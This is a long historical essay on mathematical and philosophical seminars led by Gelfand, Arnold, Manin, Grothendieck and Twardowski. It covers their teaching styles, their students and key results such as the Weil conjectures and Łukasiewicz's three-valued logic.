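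Gelfand's best-known problem, from 1960, concerned the index of an elliptic differential equation. The index is the number of independent solutions when the right-hand side is zero, minus the number of conditions the right-hand side must meet for a solution to exist. An example is f′ = g, where f and g repeat with the same period. If g is zero, the solutions are the constants, which give one independent solution. A solution exists only if the average of g is zero, which is one condition, so the index is 1 − 1 = 0. If the equation is changed slightly to f′ + εf = g, for a small nonzero ε, the only repeating solution when g is zero is zero itself, and a solution exists for every g, so the index is 0 − 0 = 0. The change lowers both numbers by one and leaves the index the same. Gelfand predicted that topology could give a general formula for the index.

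Michael Atiyah and Isadore Singer, working in the West, found the index formula within a few years. Dmitry Fuchs, whose memoir is in *Memories of Vladimir Arnold*, edited by Khesin and Tabachnikov, was then lecturing on algebraic topology to a few undergraduates, after the leaders of Moscow mathematics had declared topology dead. Moscow's experts on differential equations had good results on the index but could not understand the topological side of the new formula. So many of them came to Fuchs's lectures that he had to find a bigger room. The episode is evidence of Gelfand's good taste in problems, since mathematicians outside his circle thought this one worth solving. Their answer also exposed a gap in what Moscow's analysts knew.

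Maxim Kontsevich, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, was once a trial listener at the seminar. Kirillov names six of Gelfand's students and seminar members, including Beilinson and Drinfeld, as main contributors to the geometric Langlands programme, which links representation theory with algebraic geometry. Gerovitch counts 445 mathematical research papers and monographs by Gelfand, very few of which he wrote alone. Gelfand was always looking for promising young people for his research teams, and the seminar was a good place to find them.

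### Costs and defences

Tanya Khovanova was the trial listener for four years. In *The Designated Listener*, she writes that Gelfand called her a fool when she said she did not understand, and usually also when she said she did, because he found a fault in her explanation. She dreaded Mondays and considered giving up mathematics. She stopped blaming herself after she watched Gelfand reduce a visiting professor from Western Europe to tears by telling him for several hours that his results were neither interesting nor meaningful.

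Others stopped coming. Vladimir Tikhomirov, a Moscow professor, left partly because Gelfand had told a speaker not to answer a question from Tikhomirov's friend, saying the seminar was "for literate people". Felix Berezin, a noted mathematician and former student of Gelfand's, also left. Gelfand once told a speaker that his approach was completely wrong and asked a high school student to give the talk properly the following week.

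Dependence on Gelfand may have done more lasting harm. He found his students jobs at a time when few places would employ them, but he also often imposed his way of thinking on them. Gerovitch writes that some broke away from his influence and became outstanding mathematicians, while others never developed into original thinkers. Grigory Margulis, another Fields medallist, thought that informal circles in general tend to degenerate, because after a few generations of students nobody joins from outside.

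Refusing Gelfand did not always have consequences. In 1977 he and Beilinson independently found similar theorems, and Gelfand at once ordered Beilinson to leave Manin and become Gelfand's student. Beilinson refused, and they remained on excellent terms. When a new laboratory head later wanted to get rid of Beilinson, Gelfand arranged a transfer that saved his job.

Several people who suffered at the seminar also defended it. Khovanova admired how Gelfand ran it, because he made sure that he understood the talk, while at many other seminars it was clear that nobody understood anything. Zelevinsky thought that such a great learning experience was "worth a little suffering". Gerovitch adds that the interruptions kept everyone awake and that no speaker could hide behind rank or reputation. Kirillov says that Gelfand was never rude to him. Some of Kirillov's friends were deeply offended, however,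 and he would not judge who was right.

These are good arguments for asking hard questions, but they do not show that the insults were necessary. In Leningrad, Vladimir Rokhlin ran a successful seminar on dynamical systems in the 1960s and gave his verdicts with authority and restraint. Vershik (2021), in *The history of V. A. Rokhlin's ergodic seminar (1960–1970)*, recalls that Rokhlin disapproved of leaders who reacted to talks with unrestrained emotion. Gelfand's own position did not get the same scrutiny, and Gerovitch notes that he was the only person in the room who was safe.

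### Arnold and Manin

Vladimir Arnold started his Tuesday seminar in 1966, on dynamical systems and singularities, which are places where something smooth folds or comes to a point, such as the cusp in the bright curve of light at the bottom of a cup. He handed out a new list of problems at the start of each year according to Gerovitch, or each semester according to the former students in *Tribute to Vladimir Arnold* (2012), edited by Khesin and Tabachnikov. In the 1980s he opened almost every meeting by collecting a "harvest" of students' drafts and returning the previous batch with corrections. Alexander Givental recalled that Arnold was the only person there who kept everyone's unfinished work in mind and understood how it fitted together. Arnold could be harsh, and once told a slow student to send him weekly reports. He rarely published jointly, so his students' results usually appeared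 under their own names alone.

Manin's seminar stayed on one subject for several years and then moved to another as his interests changed. He answered his students' questions but never assigned them problems. According to the Simons Foundation's *Science Lives* (2012), Manin came back from a visit to Alexander Grothendieck in France determined to choose his own problems, and wondered whether Grothendieck's very thorough preparation of thesis topics might overwhelm students.

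Gelfand's seminar was easier for beginners to enter than Manin's, where students needed considerable technical skill to keep up. Gelfand compared Arnold and Manin to sports coaches, who work only with stars, and himself to a physical education teacher. The comparison fairly describes his audience, but Arnold and Manin, neither of whom tried to cover all of mathematics, seem to have trained excellent mathematicians with much less public humiliation.

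### After Gelfand left

The seminar began to lose people long before Gelfand left. Bernstein, Piatetski-Shapiro and David Kazhdan emigrated after the Soviet Union began to let some Jews leave in the 1970s, and Beilinson writes that nobody at the seminar could replace them. In 1977 the mathematics faculty moved to restrict open seminars. Berezin, who no longer attended Gelfand's seminar, appealed in a letter to the university's rector, who died in a climbing accident before he could act. The letter then reached the administrators Berezin had complained about, and they banned him from travelling abroad.

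Gelfand moved to the United States in 1989, according to Gerovitch, or 1990, according to Kirillov, and settled at Rutgers University in New Jersey. He held weekly seminars there in mathematics and biology, and wrote three books and more than fifty mathematical papers. His manner hardly changed. The mathematician Terence Tao recalled a session near Paris in 2000 where Gelfand's introduction lasted about as long as the talk.

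Rutgers could not give Gelfand the audience he had in Moscow, where mathematicians seldom moved away, many had undemanding jobs, and some had no other way into academic life. Gerovitch describes the Moscow seminar as an institution in its own right, whereas American mathematicians already had their own posts, offices and seminars. Gelfand also started an American version of his correspondence school, but it was much smaller.

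So many other mathematicians left Moscow at about the same time as Gelfand that it is hard to say how much the city lost through his departure alone. Lando cites an estimate that more than 1,000 mathematicians moved from Russia to the United States after the Soviet Union broke up, and that over 300 found permanent university posts there. By his count, more than 30 of the 80 invited speakers at the 1986 International Congress of Mathematicians came from the Soviet Union, but only 5 of about 170 came from Russia in 2010. Economic collapse and open borders would probably have emptied the seminar even if Gelfand had stayed.

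Gerovitch also suggests that official pressure helped make the seminar intense by forcing talented people into one small community. This has some merit, but Lando dates the golden period of Soviet mathematics from the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s, so it was well under way before the worst exclusions began. Lando also thinks those exclusions deprived Soviet science of a good deal of talent.

Arnold's seminar continued until he died in 2010. Manin's seminar, which had begun in Moscow, ended after his death in January 2023. MPIM's *Seminar on Algebra, Geometry and Physics* (2023), which announced a memorial session at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, explains that the seminar had always been "tailor-made to his personality".

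## Grothendieck's seminar near Paris, 1958 to 1970

Alexander Grothendieck (1928–2014) joined the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHÉS), near Paris, soon after it opened in 1958. Over the next twelve years, he and his students rebuilt algebraic geometry, largely to prove conjectures about counting the solutions of equations. He had a plan for the whole subject, and most of his students worked on parts of it. He left the institute in 1970. Three years later his best-known student, Pierre Deligne, proved the last of the conjectures by a method that was not in the plan. In the 1980s Grothendieck accused his former students of burying his work.

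### Counting solutions

André Weil published the conjectures in 1949. They concern equations over finite fields, which are finite number systems where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 form such a field if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5.

In this field the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has eight solutions. When x is 0, 2 or 3, the right-hand side is 1, so y can be 1 or 4. When x is 4, the right-hand side is 4, so y can be 2 or 3. When x is 1, the right-hand side is 3, which is not a square. Geometers also count one point at infinity, for a total of nine.

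Larger fields with 25, 125 and in general 5ⁿ elements contain this one, and the equation has more solutions in them. A single formula gives every count:

Nₙ = 5ⁿ + 1 − αⁿ − βⁿ

Here α and β are the two roots of t² + 3t + 5 = 0. Their sum is −3, so N₁ = 5 + 1 + 3 = 9, as before. The sum of their squares is −1, so N₂ = 25 + 1 + 1 = 27. Both roots are complex numbers of absolute value √5, so the count Nₙ differs from 5ⁿ + 1 by at most twice the square root of 5ⁿ.

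Weil had proved similar results for all curves. He conjectured that for equations defining a smooth figure of any dimension, the counts come from the powers of a fixed list of numbers. The list divides into groups, whose sizes should depend on the shape formed by the complex solutions of the same equations. For y² = x³ + x + 1 that shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Topologists describe it by the numbers 1, 2, 1, because it has one piece, two independent loops and one closed surface. The formula likewise contains one number in group 0 (the number 1), two in group 1 (α and β) and one in group 2 (the number 5). The last conjecture, an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, is that for a field of q elements every number in group i has absolute value q^(i/2).

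Cohomology is the branch of topology that produces counts like 1, 2, 1, along with vector spaces that carry more information. Solomon Lefschetz had found a formula that uses these spaces to count the points a map leaves fixed. In any field containing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, those are the only elements that stay the same when raised to the fifth power, so the map that raises every coordinate to the fifth power fixes only the nine points already counted on the curve. With a suitable cohomology theory, Lefschetz's formula would therefore turn Weil's counts into sums of powers.

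Ordinary cohomology doesn't work here because it relies on points being close together in a continuous space, a structure finite fields lack. A talk by Jean-Pierre Serre in 1958 gave Grothendieck the idea of using certain coverings of a space in place of its open subsets. Illusie, Beilinson and colleagues recount in *Reminiscences of Grothendieck and His School* that Grothendieck was confident this "étale" cohomology would work in every dimension once it worked for curves. He developed it with Michael Artin and Jean-Louis Verdier in the seminar of 1963–64.

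### Families over a base

The new theory needed a broader concept of a geometric object, and Grothendieck introduced the scheme to provide it. Schemes start from a space attached to any commutative ring, which is a system where one can add, subtract and multiply, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The space attached to the integers has one point for each prime number and one more for the rational numbers.

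The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 then defines a single object over this space. The curve with nine points lies above the point 5, and the curve over the rational numbers lies above the extra point. The curves above 2 and 31 each have a singular point. Mathematicians could now treat all these curves as one family and carry information from one member to another. Schemes also allow a nonzero quantity ε whose square is zero, which gave an exact meaning to the infinitely near curves that Severi and Enriques had quarrelled about.

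Grothendieck preferred to study a whole family over a base even when he wanted a result about one object. Luc Illusie, who joined the seminar in 1964, explains why in Persson's *Interview of Luc Illusie* (2012). One of the first things to prove about étale cohomology was that its groups are finite. Mathematicians already knew this for curves, but it looked intractable in higher dimensions. Grothendieck generalized the statement by allowing the space to have singularities, letting the coefficients vary from point to point, and replacing the space with a family of spaces over any base.

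The more general statement is easier to prove because one can work a dimension at a time. A surface, for example, can be cut into curves that lie over the points of a line. One first calculates the cohomology of each curve, then the cohomology of the line with those results as coefficients. The original statement would not have covered these steps, because the coefficients vary along the line and some of the curves are usually singular. One still has to prove that the cohomology of the family matches that of each curve in it, which took a lot of work. Illusie says that people often misunderstand Grothendieck's taste for generality, and that he wanted statements flexible enough to prove. That is a fair defence of this example, but it is harder to apply to some of the thesis topics he chose.

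### Tuesdays and long afternoons

The seminar's full name was the Séminaire de Géométrie Algébrique du Bois-Marie, and mathematicians cite its volumes as SGA 1 to SGA 7. In Illusie's time it met on Tuesdays at 2:15 for an hour and a half, followed by tea. Grothendieck gave most of the talks. When he assigned one to someone else, he usually supplied notes he had prepared over the summer or earlier. He also asked his students to write up the talks. He gave them much of the argument in writing and asked them to complete it, whereas R. L. Moore had forbidden his students to read existing proofs.

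Illusie arrived knowing no algebraic geometry. His adviser, Henri Cartan, had suggested that he extend Atiyah and Singer's index formula from one equation to a family of them. Grothendieck told him that his approach would not work and explained a better one. Illusie could not follow most of it, but he used it later. Grothendieck then asked him to write up the first lecture of the coming seminar. Illusie took about a month and produced some fifty pages. Grothendieck considered that a reasonable length, and when Christian Houzel brought him ten pages on another subject, he told Houzel to come back when he had written fifty.

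Illusie had also given Grothendieck a paper of his own that he considered finished, and got it back black with pencil marks. Grothendieck wanted changes to the organisation, the style and even the French, and Illusie thought he was right every time. They went through such drafts at Grothendieck's house in Bures-sur-Yvette, starting at two. They stopped for a walk or tea around four, worked again until dinner with the family at seven, and then went back to the office, where Grothendieck liked to improvise a lesson. At half past eleven he walked Illusie to the last train.

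Later, the students took on more of the work. In 1966 Grothendieck asked Illusie and Pierre Berthelot to give most of the talks for SGA 6 from his notes. Illusie suggested stating one part over a much more general base, and Grothendieck liked the change. Berthelot proved a theorem that Grothendieck had wanted but did not know how to prove. Grothendieck said Berthelot was "still more functorized than I am", meaning even keener on general constructions. So the students could improve on the plan, but the improvements Illusie remembers all went in the direction Grothendieck already favoured.

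Grothendieck was also writing a huge treatise, *Éléments de géométrie algébrique* (EGA), with the older mathematician Jean Dieudonné. Grothendieck drafted each section, Dieudonné corrected and often rewrote it, and Grothendieck revised the result. Every assertion had to have a proof or a reference, partly because it was easy to make mistakes in unfamiliar material. Outsiders could therefore check the school's work much more easily than if it had relied on its leader's intuition. But Grothendieck was less careful with what he called routine verifications. The Dutch geometer Frans Oort once found that two routes through one of his diagrams gave different results when they should have agreed.

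### Illusie's two problems

Grothendieck considered EGA's treatment of the Künneth formula a mess, and he first asked Illusie to improve it. The formula gives the cohomology of a product from that of its factors. For example, a torus is the product of two circles. A circle's cohomology has dimension 1 in degrees 0 and 1, which can be written as 1 + t. Squaring this gives 1 + 2t + t², so the torus's cohomology has dimensions 1, 2 and 1 in degrees 0, 1 and 2. EGA dealt with products of families over a base, which required about a dozen overlapping calculations. Grothendieck wanted one formula in the language of derived categories, which Verdier had developed for treating whole chains of groups and maps as single objects.

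Illusie soon got stuck. He could write the formula when the two families were independent in a technical sense, but the general case required combining two rings over a third without losing information. For example, combining two copies of arithmetic modulo 2 over the whole numbers in the ordinary way gives arithmetic modulo 2 again, with no record that 2 was set equal to 0 in both copies. A "derived" product keeps that record but is not an ordinary ring, and the American mathematician Daniel Quillen was only then working out a theory of such objects. Illusie gave up on the problem, and in 2012 he said it remained to be done.

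Grothendieck gave Illusie the second problem in late 1967 or early 1968, when Illusie had a small published paper but no thesis. He spent an afternoon describing several questions about deformations, which are small changes to a geometric object. The two crossing lines xy = 0 are a simple case. A small change gives xy + εg(x, y) = 0, where ε² = 0 and g is any polynomial. Replacing x by x + εa and y by y + εb, for polynomials a and b, adds ε(ay + bx) to the left-hand side. Suitable a and b cancel everything in g except its constant term. Up to a change of coordinates, then, the only deformations are xy = cε, one for each number c.

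For more complicated objects a deformation may not exist, and the question is what prevents it. Grothendieck noticed that the answers for modules, groups, schemes and maps between schemes all involved the same object, which he called the cotangent complex. It extends the differentials of ordinary calculus so that they also work at singular points. His version was too short to deal with every obstruction. Quillen and Michel André had independently constructed longer ones, but only for rings. Illusie saw that he could extend an important lemma in André's construction from rings to schemes, and he had most of his main results within a few months. He finished in about two years and defended the thesis in 1971.

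Both problems needed ideas that people outside the school were developing. The ideas for the second were ready, and Illusie knew where to find them. The French system also gave him time to fail at the first. He had held a research post at the Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique since 1963, and a *thèse d'État*, the main French doctorate of the time, could take seven or eight years. A student with three years of funding would have had little to show at the end of it.

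### Topics for Grothendieck himself

Others had less luck with their topics. Lucile Bégueri-Poitou was supposed to develop a theory of finiteness conditions for toposes, a very general replacement for spaces. Illusie calls the subject hard and thankless. Bégueri-Poitou stopped working with Grothendieck, and years later wrote a thesis that answered a completely different question of his. Monique Hakim finished her work on schemes over toposes, but she was unhappy with the topic and later moved to quite different mathematics. Michel Raynaud apparently disliked his topic too, so he found another himself, which impressed Grothendieck.

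Some students had trouble with Grothendieck's corrections. He asked John Coates to write up lectures on motives, a proposed common source for the different cohomology theories. Grothendieck returned the notes covered in changes, and Coates gave up. Steven Kleiman eventually wrote up the part on the standard conjectures.

Vladimir Drinfeld, who had learned mathematics in Moscow, objected to these topics when Illusie described them in 2007. He said that a thesis on coherent morphisms of toposes was "bad for most students". Illusie agreed that such topics were good for Grothendieck but not for students, and added that Grothendieck left his students the problems he could not solve. I think Drinfeld was right. A general theory of toposes might be valuable to someone who already knows many uses for it, but a beginner cannot tell whether the work is going well. Yuri Manin, who decided after visiting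 Grothendieck never to assign problems, had worried about something similar.

### What the seminar missed

An instructive mistake in the seminar concerned traces. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the trace on a chain of groups is found by alternately adding and subtracting the traces on each group. In SGA 5, Grothendieck explained on the board that if a chain B is built from two others, A and C, and a map acts compatibly on all three, then the trace on B is the sum of the traces on A and C. This seemed so natural that nobody noticed the mistake.

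In derived categories, the trace of a map on an object need not equal the sum of the traces on its two pieces. A counterexample uses numbers of the form a + bε, with ε² = 0. Let B consist of two copies of this number system, with multiplication by ε as the map from the first copy to the second. The map that multiplies the first copy by ε and the second by 0 has trace ε − 0 = ε on B. But certain maps count as zero in derived categories, and this map is one of them when either copy is considered separately. It is therefore compatible with the zero map on both pieces, where both traces are 0.

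Grothendieck had asked Daniel Ferrand to write up a construction of the determinant, which contains more information than the trace. Ferrand got stuck, tried the simpler statement about traces and found a counterexample. Deligne then repaired the theory by keeping track of how B is built, and Illusie developed a more general version in his thesis. The mistake is good evidence that Grothendieck was right to make students write everything out, since an expert audience had accepted the claim after only hearing it.

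Grothendieck's seminar at Bures ignored automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions with many uses in number theory, while other mathematicians made rapid progress on them in the 1960s. Illusie finds this strange. Grothendieck liked to connect different parts of mathematics and knew a great deal about the groups involved. Illusie thinks he might have constructed the étale representations attached to modular forms, as Deligne did, but suspects that the computational side of the subject did not appeal to him. Automorphic forms and the seminar's algebraic geometry came together only in 1972, at a meeting in Antwerp. Illusie and colleagues also discuss a delay that was not Grothendieck's fault. He asked to give six or seven talks on motives at the Bourbaki seminar in Paris, and the organisers thought that was too many.

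### Deligne's way round

Grothendieck's interests began to change after the student revolt of May 1968. He admired Mao, read physics and biology, and came to think that mathematics was an indecent luxury when human survival was in doubt. He resigned from IHÉS in 1970. The usual explanation is that he had learned some of the institute's money came from the Ministry of Defence. That year he founded an ecological group, *Survivre*, and handed out its literature from a small cardboard suitcase at the international congress in Nice. Illusie rejects the theory that he was exhausted, because he was still proving fundamental results and gave a beautiful course at the Collège de France in 1970–71.

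By then étale cohomology had yielded all of the Weil conjectures except the last, about absolute values. Grothendieck had planned to deduce that one from two statements he called the standard conjectures. nLab's *Standard Conjectures on Algebraic Cycles* quotes his 1968 summary of them. The first, the Lefschetz standard conjecture, is that certain algebraic cycles exist. Algebraic cycles are combinations of the smaller figures that polynomial equations define inside a given figure. He described the second, the Hodge standard conjecture, as "a statement of positivity".

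Grothendieck planned to use the two standard conjectures to define lengths on the cohomology spaces. Positivity guarantees that squared lengths are never negative. Over a field of q elements, the map that raises coordinates to the power q would multiply every squared length in group i by qⁱ. If the same map multiplies some vector by α, it multiplies that vector's squared length by |α|². So |α|² = qⁱ, which is what Weil had conjectured. But nobody could prove the standard conjectures.

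Deligne announced a proof without them in 1973. He first showed that the absolute values exceed the predicted values by a factor of at most q^(1/2). To do this, he sliced a figure into a family over a line, a technique he and Nicholas Katz had lectured on in SGA 7. He also adapted a method Robert Rankin had used on modular forms in 1939.

He removed the error by taking products of a figure with itself. If α belongs to group i of the figure, then by the Künneth formula αᵏ belongs to group ki of the product of k copies. The estimate for the product is |α|ᵏ ≤ q^(ki/2 + 1/2), and taking kth roots gives |α| ≤ q^(i/2 + 1/(2k)). This holds for every k, so |α| is at most q^(i/2). A symmetry in the list of numbers shows that it cannot be smaller.

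The proof depends heavily on what the school had built, so it is a success for Grothendieck's programme as well as for Deligne. It also needed an idea from a subject that the seminar had neglected. According to Persson's interview, Grothendieck was dissatisfied because he thought the standard conjectures should have come first, with everything else following from them. He also wanted them for the theory of motives, which helps explain his reaction.

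### The charge of burial

Grothendieck made his accusations in *Récoltes et semailles* (Harvests and Sowings), a memoir of well over a thousand pages that he sent to colleagues in the mid-1980s and Gallimard published in 2022. In long sections called "The Burial", he wrote that his former students had used his ideas while hiding where they came from, and had abandoned the larger vision. He blamed Deligne most, and Verdier too. He also complained that the lectures of SGA 5, which ended in 1966, came out only in 1977, after Deligne had published a shorter book under the title *SGA 4½*. Deligne wrote in his introduction that the shorter book was meant to help non-experts use étale cohomology.

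Serre, who had been a close colleague rather than a student, replied in a 1985 letter that Grothendieck had not asked the most obvious question, why he himself had abandoned the work. Illusie found it sad that Grothendieck had become so bitter towards mathematicians, "in a kind of paranoid way". He also gave an innocent explanation for one of the gaps, saying that Verdier never published his thesis on derived categories because the manuscript did not yet cover derived functors, its signs were causing trouble and Verdier had become interested in other subjects.

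Parts of the complaint have some basis. Eleven years is a long time to wait for a seminar that many people needed, and some credit may well have gone to the wrong people in the meantime. The claim that the students abandoned his programme is much weaker. Some changed subjects, Verdier to analytic geometry and Jean Giraud to resolving singularities, but students of Luzin and Moore had done the same with good results. Others stayed, including Berthelot, who built a full theory of crystalline cohomology from a sketch by Grothendieck, and Illusie, who extended it. Grothendieck was friendly but not very interested when Illusie tried to explain this work to him in 1982, and seemed to find it technical and narrow.

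Mathematicians still study the standard conjectures. *Incidence equivalence, a survey* (2026) explains that positivity follows from classical results over the complex numbers. In that setting, the Lefschetz standard conjecture would follow from the Hodge conjecture, a problem about which cohomology classes come from algebraic cycles.

Positivity is much harder over finite fields, and most of the progress concerns abelian varieties. These are higher-dimensional relatives of the curve y² = x³ + x + 1, and their points can be added together. *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds* (2026) uses a theorem of Giuseppe Ancona that proves a version of the Hodge standard conjecture for four-dimensional abelian varieties. James Milne had shown that the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication, which have an especially large number of symmetries, would imply the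 Hodge standard conjecture for all abelian varieties. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released an AI-written proof of that case of the Hodge conjecture, so the Hodge standard conjecture now holds for all abelian varieties. Xie (2026) surveys this result and others in *What the Machine Invented*. In November 2026 *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (Broe and Jiang, 2026) finished the four-dimensional case of a related conjecture about cycles.

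The standard conjectures still appear to be open for geometric objects in general. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), the October results did not solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Hodge conjecture. *On the Hodge conjecture for hyper-Kähler varieties of generalized Kummer type* (2026), from the same month, still lists the good properties of motives that would follow from a proof of the standard conjectures.

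## Twardowski's seminar in Lwów and its root in Brentano's teaching

Kazimierz Twardowski (1866–1938) became a professor of philosophy in Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, in 1895 and taught there for 35 years. He published fairly little and built no philosophical system, but his students held chairs across Poland between the world wars. Some of them made Warsaw a leading centre of mathematical logic, a subject in which he did no research. Twardowski often said that he modelled his teaching on Franz Brentano's in Vienna. But the two men differed in how they treated students who disagreed with them.

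### Brentano in Vienna

Brentano (1838–1917), a former Catholic priest, began teaching in Vienna in 1874. That year he published a book on psychology whose best-known claim is that every mental act is directed at an object. A person who hopes, for example, hopes for something, whereas a stone is not about anything. Brentano also held that philosophy should use the method of natural science, which in practice meant describing inner experience carefully and taking one limited question at a time.

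Brentano's students took his teaching in different directions. Carl Stumpf did experiments on how people hear musical tones. Alexius Meinong developed a general theory of objects, including ones that do not exist. Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, which studies how things appear in experience. Anton Marty, who taught in Prague, stayed much closer to Brentano, and Marty's pupils later edited Brentano's manuscripts.

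Brożek, Grądzka and Nowicki (2024), in *Philosophical Education in the Lvov-Warsaw School*, write that Brentano could not tolerate dissent, especially from his own students. They say this to praise Twardowski and give no examples, but Husserl also remembered Brentano as very sensitive to departures from his firm convictions. Severi, who also disliked contradiction, had the power to hold back a career, but Brentano could do little to prevent his students' departures. He gave up his chair in 1880 because Austrian law did not let a former priest marry, and he spent his last 15 years in Vienna as an unsalaried lecturer. He could not supervise the theses his students needed for university posts, so he sent Husserl to Stumpf in Halle.

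### The golden mountain

Twardowski was one of Brentano's last students. His *On the Content and Object of Presentations* (1894) dealt with a difficulty in Brentano's claim that every presentation has an object. A presentation is the act of having something in mind, before any judgment about whether it exists. When someone thinks of a golden mountain, it is hard to say what the object is, since no such mountain exists. One might answer that the object is in the thinker's mind.

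Twardowski replied that this confuses the object of a thought with its content. A golden mountain would be made of gold, but the content of a thought about it is not. That content exists whenever somebody has the thought, even though the mountain never exists. Two thoughts can also have different contents but the same object. For example, "the birthplace of Mozart" and "the city on the site of the Roman Juvavum" bring different things to mind, but both refer to Salzburg.

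Twardowski explained the confusion between the content and the object of a thought by looking at adjectives. Some adjectives, like "red" in "red car", only describe the noun, while others change its meaning, so a "false friend" is not a friend. "Painted" can do either. A painted landscape may be a real valley that somebody has painted, or it may be the picture, which is not a landscape. Similarly, "the presented object" can mean the mountain or the content in the thinker's mind.

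Twardowski concluded that even the thought of a round square has an object, though one that cannot exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kazimierz Twardowski*, he was arguing mainly against philosophers who accepted possible objects, such as the golden mountain, but not impossible ones. The book strongly influenced Meinong and Husserl. It is also a good example of the method Twardowski taught. He took a word that philosophers were using in two senses and did no more than separate the senses with examples.

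### A key to the reading room

*Kazimierz Twardowski's Lvov Chronology* (Brożek and Jadacki, 2021) dates Twardowski's first lecture in Lwów to 15 November 1895. His philosophy seminar, the first on Polish soil, began in 1897. He lectured to full halls at seven in the morning in spring and at eight in winter. In 1904–05 one of his classes had 112 members. He moved it to his flat and tried to limit it to 30, but ended up with about 50.

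Students first had to take an introductory seminar, where they summarised classic philosophical texts as faithfully and clearly as they could. Twardowski corrected every summary, sometimes for nearly a hundred students. To enter the main seminar, a student needed good summaries, a preliminary paper and an excellent attendance record. Unlike R. L. Moore, who banned reading, Twardowski taught his students to state other people's views accurately before criticising them.

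Members of the main seminar each got a desk and a key to a reading room that was open from seven in the morning until ten at night. Its library, which Twardowski had started with his own books, held 8,000 volumes by 1930. He spent eight or nine hours a day on the seminar and kept the hour after noon free for anyone who wanted to see him. His rules forbade taking books out of the building or handing in a paper even slightly late, and a student who missed two or three meetings without a reason lost his place. When members once pleaded for a student he had expelled, Twardowski reportedly said that the man lacked the intellect for philosophy if he had failed to understand the rules, and the character for it if he had broken them deliberately.

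Twardowski was gentler in discussion. Stefan Baley, who became a psychologist, recalled that students often brought him half-formed ideas and he stated them clearly. If a student argued against him, Twardowski first showed how strong the argument was, then cautiously gave his objections. Gelfand's listeners also came away understanding a subject better, though many had to put up with insults.

Brożek and colleagues collect several such recollections, but most are obituaries and anniversary tributes, so they hardly represent students who gave up. Tadeusz Czeżowski, an admirer, admitted that it was a tough school and that many rebelled. Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz recalled that Twardowski treated Poles, Jews and Ukrainians alike. Women wrote about a third of the nearly 50 doctoral theses Twardowski supervised. He was less even-handed in politics, and in 1907, when Ukrainian students were demanding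 their own university or instruction in both languages, he joined the delegation that took to Vienna a declaration that the university should remain Polish.

Teaching took up most of the time Twardowski might have spent on his own research. In 1920 he signed a contract to write a history of philosophy within two years, but he never wrote it.

### Clear and unclear style

Twardowski set out his main demand in a short essay on clear and unclear philosophical style, published in 1919. He argued that thinking and language are so closely connected that someone who cannot write clearly is not thinking clearly either. He therefore rejected the common excuse that obscure philosophers have deep thoughts that are hard to express, and held that readers need not struggle to work out what such philosophers mean. According to *Twardowski o języku filozofii i zasadach krytyki naukowej*, he had earlier cited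 Nietzsche as a philosopher whose system rests on an ambiguous word or formula.

Ajdukiewicz summed up the training in three rules: students should know what they are thinking about, speak so that an attentive listener will think about the same thing, and assert a claim only as firmly as their arguments allow. Because these rules concern how to argue, a materialist and a believer in immortal souls can both follow them.

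Roman Ingarden, a Polish student of Husserl's, objected that a demand for absolute clarity leads philosophers to neglect genuine problems. He had a point, because a problem can be unclear when nobody has yet found the right concepts for it. Brentano's talk of "objects" was unclear in this way before 1894, and it was still worth Twardowski's effort to clarify it. The demand for clarity works better as a standard for finished papers than as a test of which problems deserve attention. Another critic, Wincenty Lutosławski, complained that Twardowski and his students were always sharpening knives and never cutting anything, but the students' later work is the best answer to that complaint.

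### A third truth value

Jan Łukasiewicz first heard about the new kinds of logic in Twardowski's lectures in 1898, according to *Antypsychologizm i formalizm Jana Łukasiewicza* (2008). He took a chair in Warsaw when its university reopened in 1915, and by 1918 he had worked out a logic with three truth values.

In ordinary logic every sentence is either true, with the value 1, or false, with the value 0. Łukasiewicz doubted this for sentences about a future that nothing has yet settled, such as "I will visit Warsaw next year". If the sentence is already true, the visit seems unavoidable, and if it is already false, the visit seems impossible. He gave such sentences the value ½. "Not p" then has the value 1 − p, "p and q" has the lower of the two values, and "p or q" has the higher. "If p, then q" has the value 1 when p is no higher than q, and 1 − p + q otherwise:

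| If p, then q | q = 1 | q = ½ | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| p = ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| p = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four corners are the ordinary rules. But when p is ½, "p or not p" is also ½, so the law that every sentence or its negation is true no longer always holds, though "if p, then p" still does.

The third value also made it possible to calculate the value of "it is possible that p" from the value of p alone. Two-valued logic doesn't allow this. "It is possible that p" must be true when p is true, but when p is false it may be true or false, because some false sentences could have been true. With three values, the natural rule is that "it is possible that p" is false when p is 0 and true otherwise. Alfred Tarski, then a student in Warsaw, noticed that "if not p, then p" has exactly these values, as the table shows.

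In this system, "I will visit Warsaw next year and I will not" also gets the value ½, although it looks plainly false. The value of an "and" sentence depends only on the values of its parts, so if both visits are undecided, the contradiction gets the same value as "I will visit Warsaw next year and Anna will visit Kraków". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lvov-Warsaw School* reports that such difficulties changed Łukasiewicz's view of logic. He had thought one of the rival systems might turn out to describe the world correctly, but later came to regard them more as useful instruments.

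### Students who disagreed

Stanisław Leśniewski took his doctorate under Twardowski in 1912 and later constructed three connected systems that he hoped would serve as a foundation for mathematics. One of them, mereology, came out of his work on Bertrand Russell's paradox, in which the class of all classes that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Leśniewski treated a class as a whole made up of its parts, as a wall is made up of bricks. In his system every class is a member of itself, so the classes Russell described do not exist and the paradox cannot arise. But the system is weaker than set theory and could not replace it.

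Leśniewski also believed that only physical inscriptions exist, so there are only as many sentences as people have written down. His student Tarski answered that the logical consequences of a set of sentences cannot be limited to those somebody has formulated.

Tadeusz Kotarbiński went further and held that only physical things exist. On his view, "whiteness is a property of snow" is a misleading way to say that snow is white. He also denied that there are mental contents, which Twardowski had become known for distinguishing from the objects of thought. Brentano had come to a similar view late in life, though he counted souls as things too.

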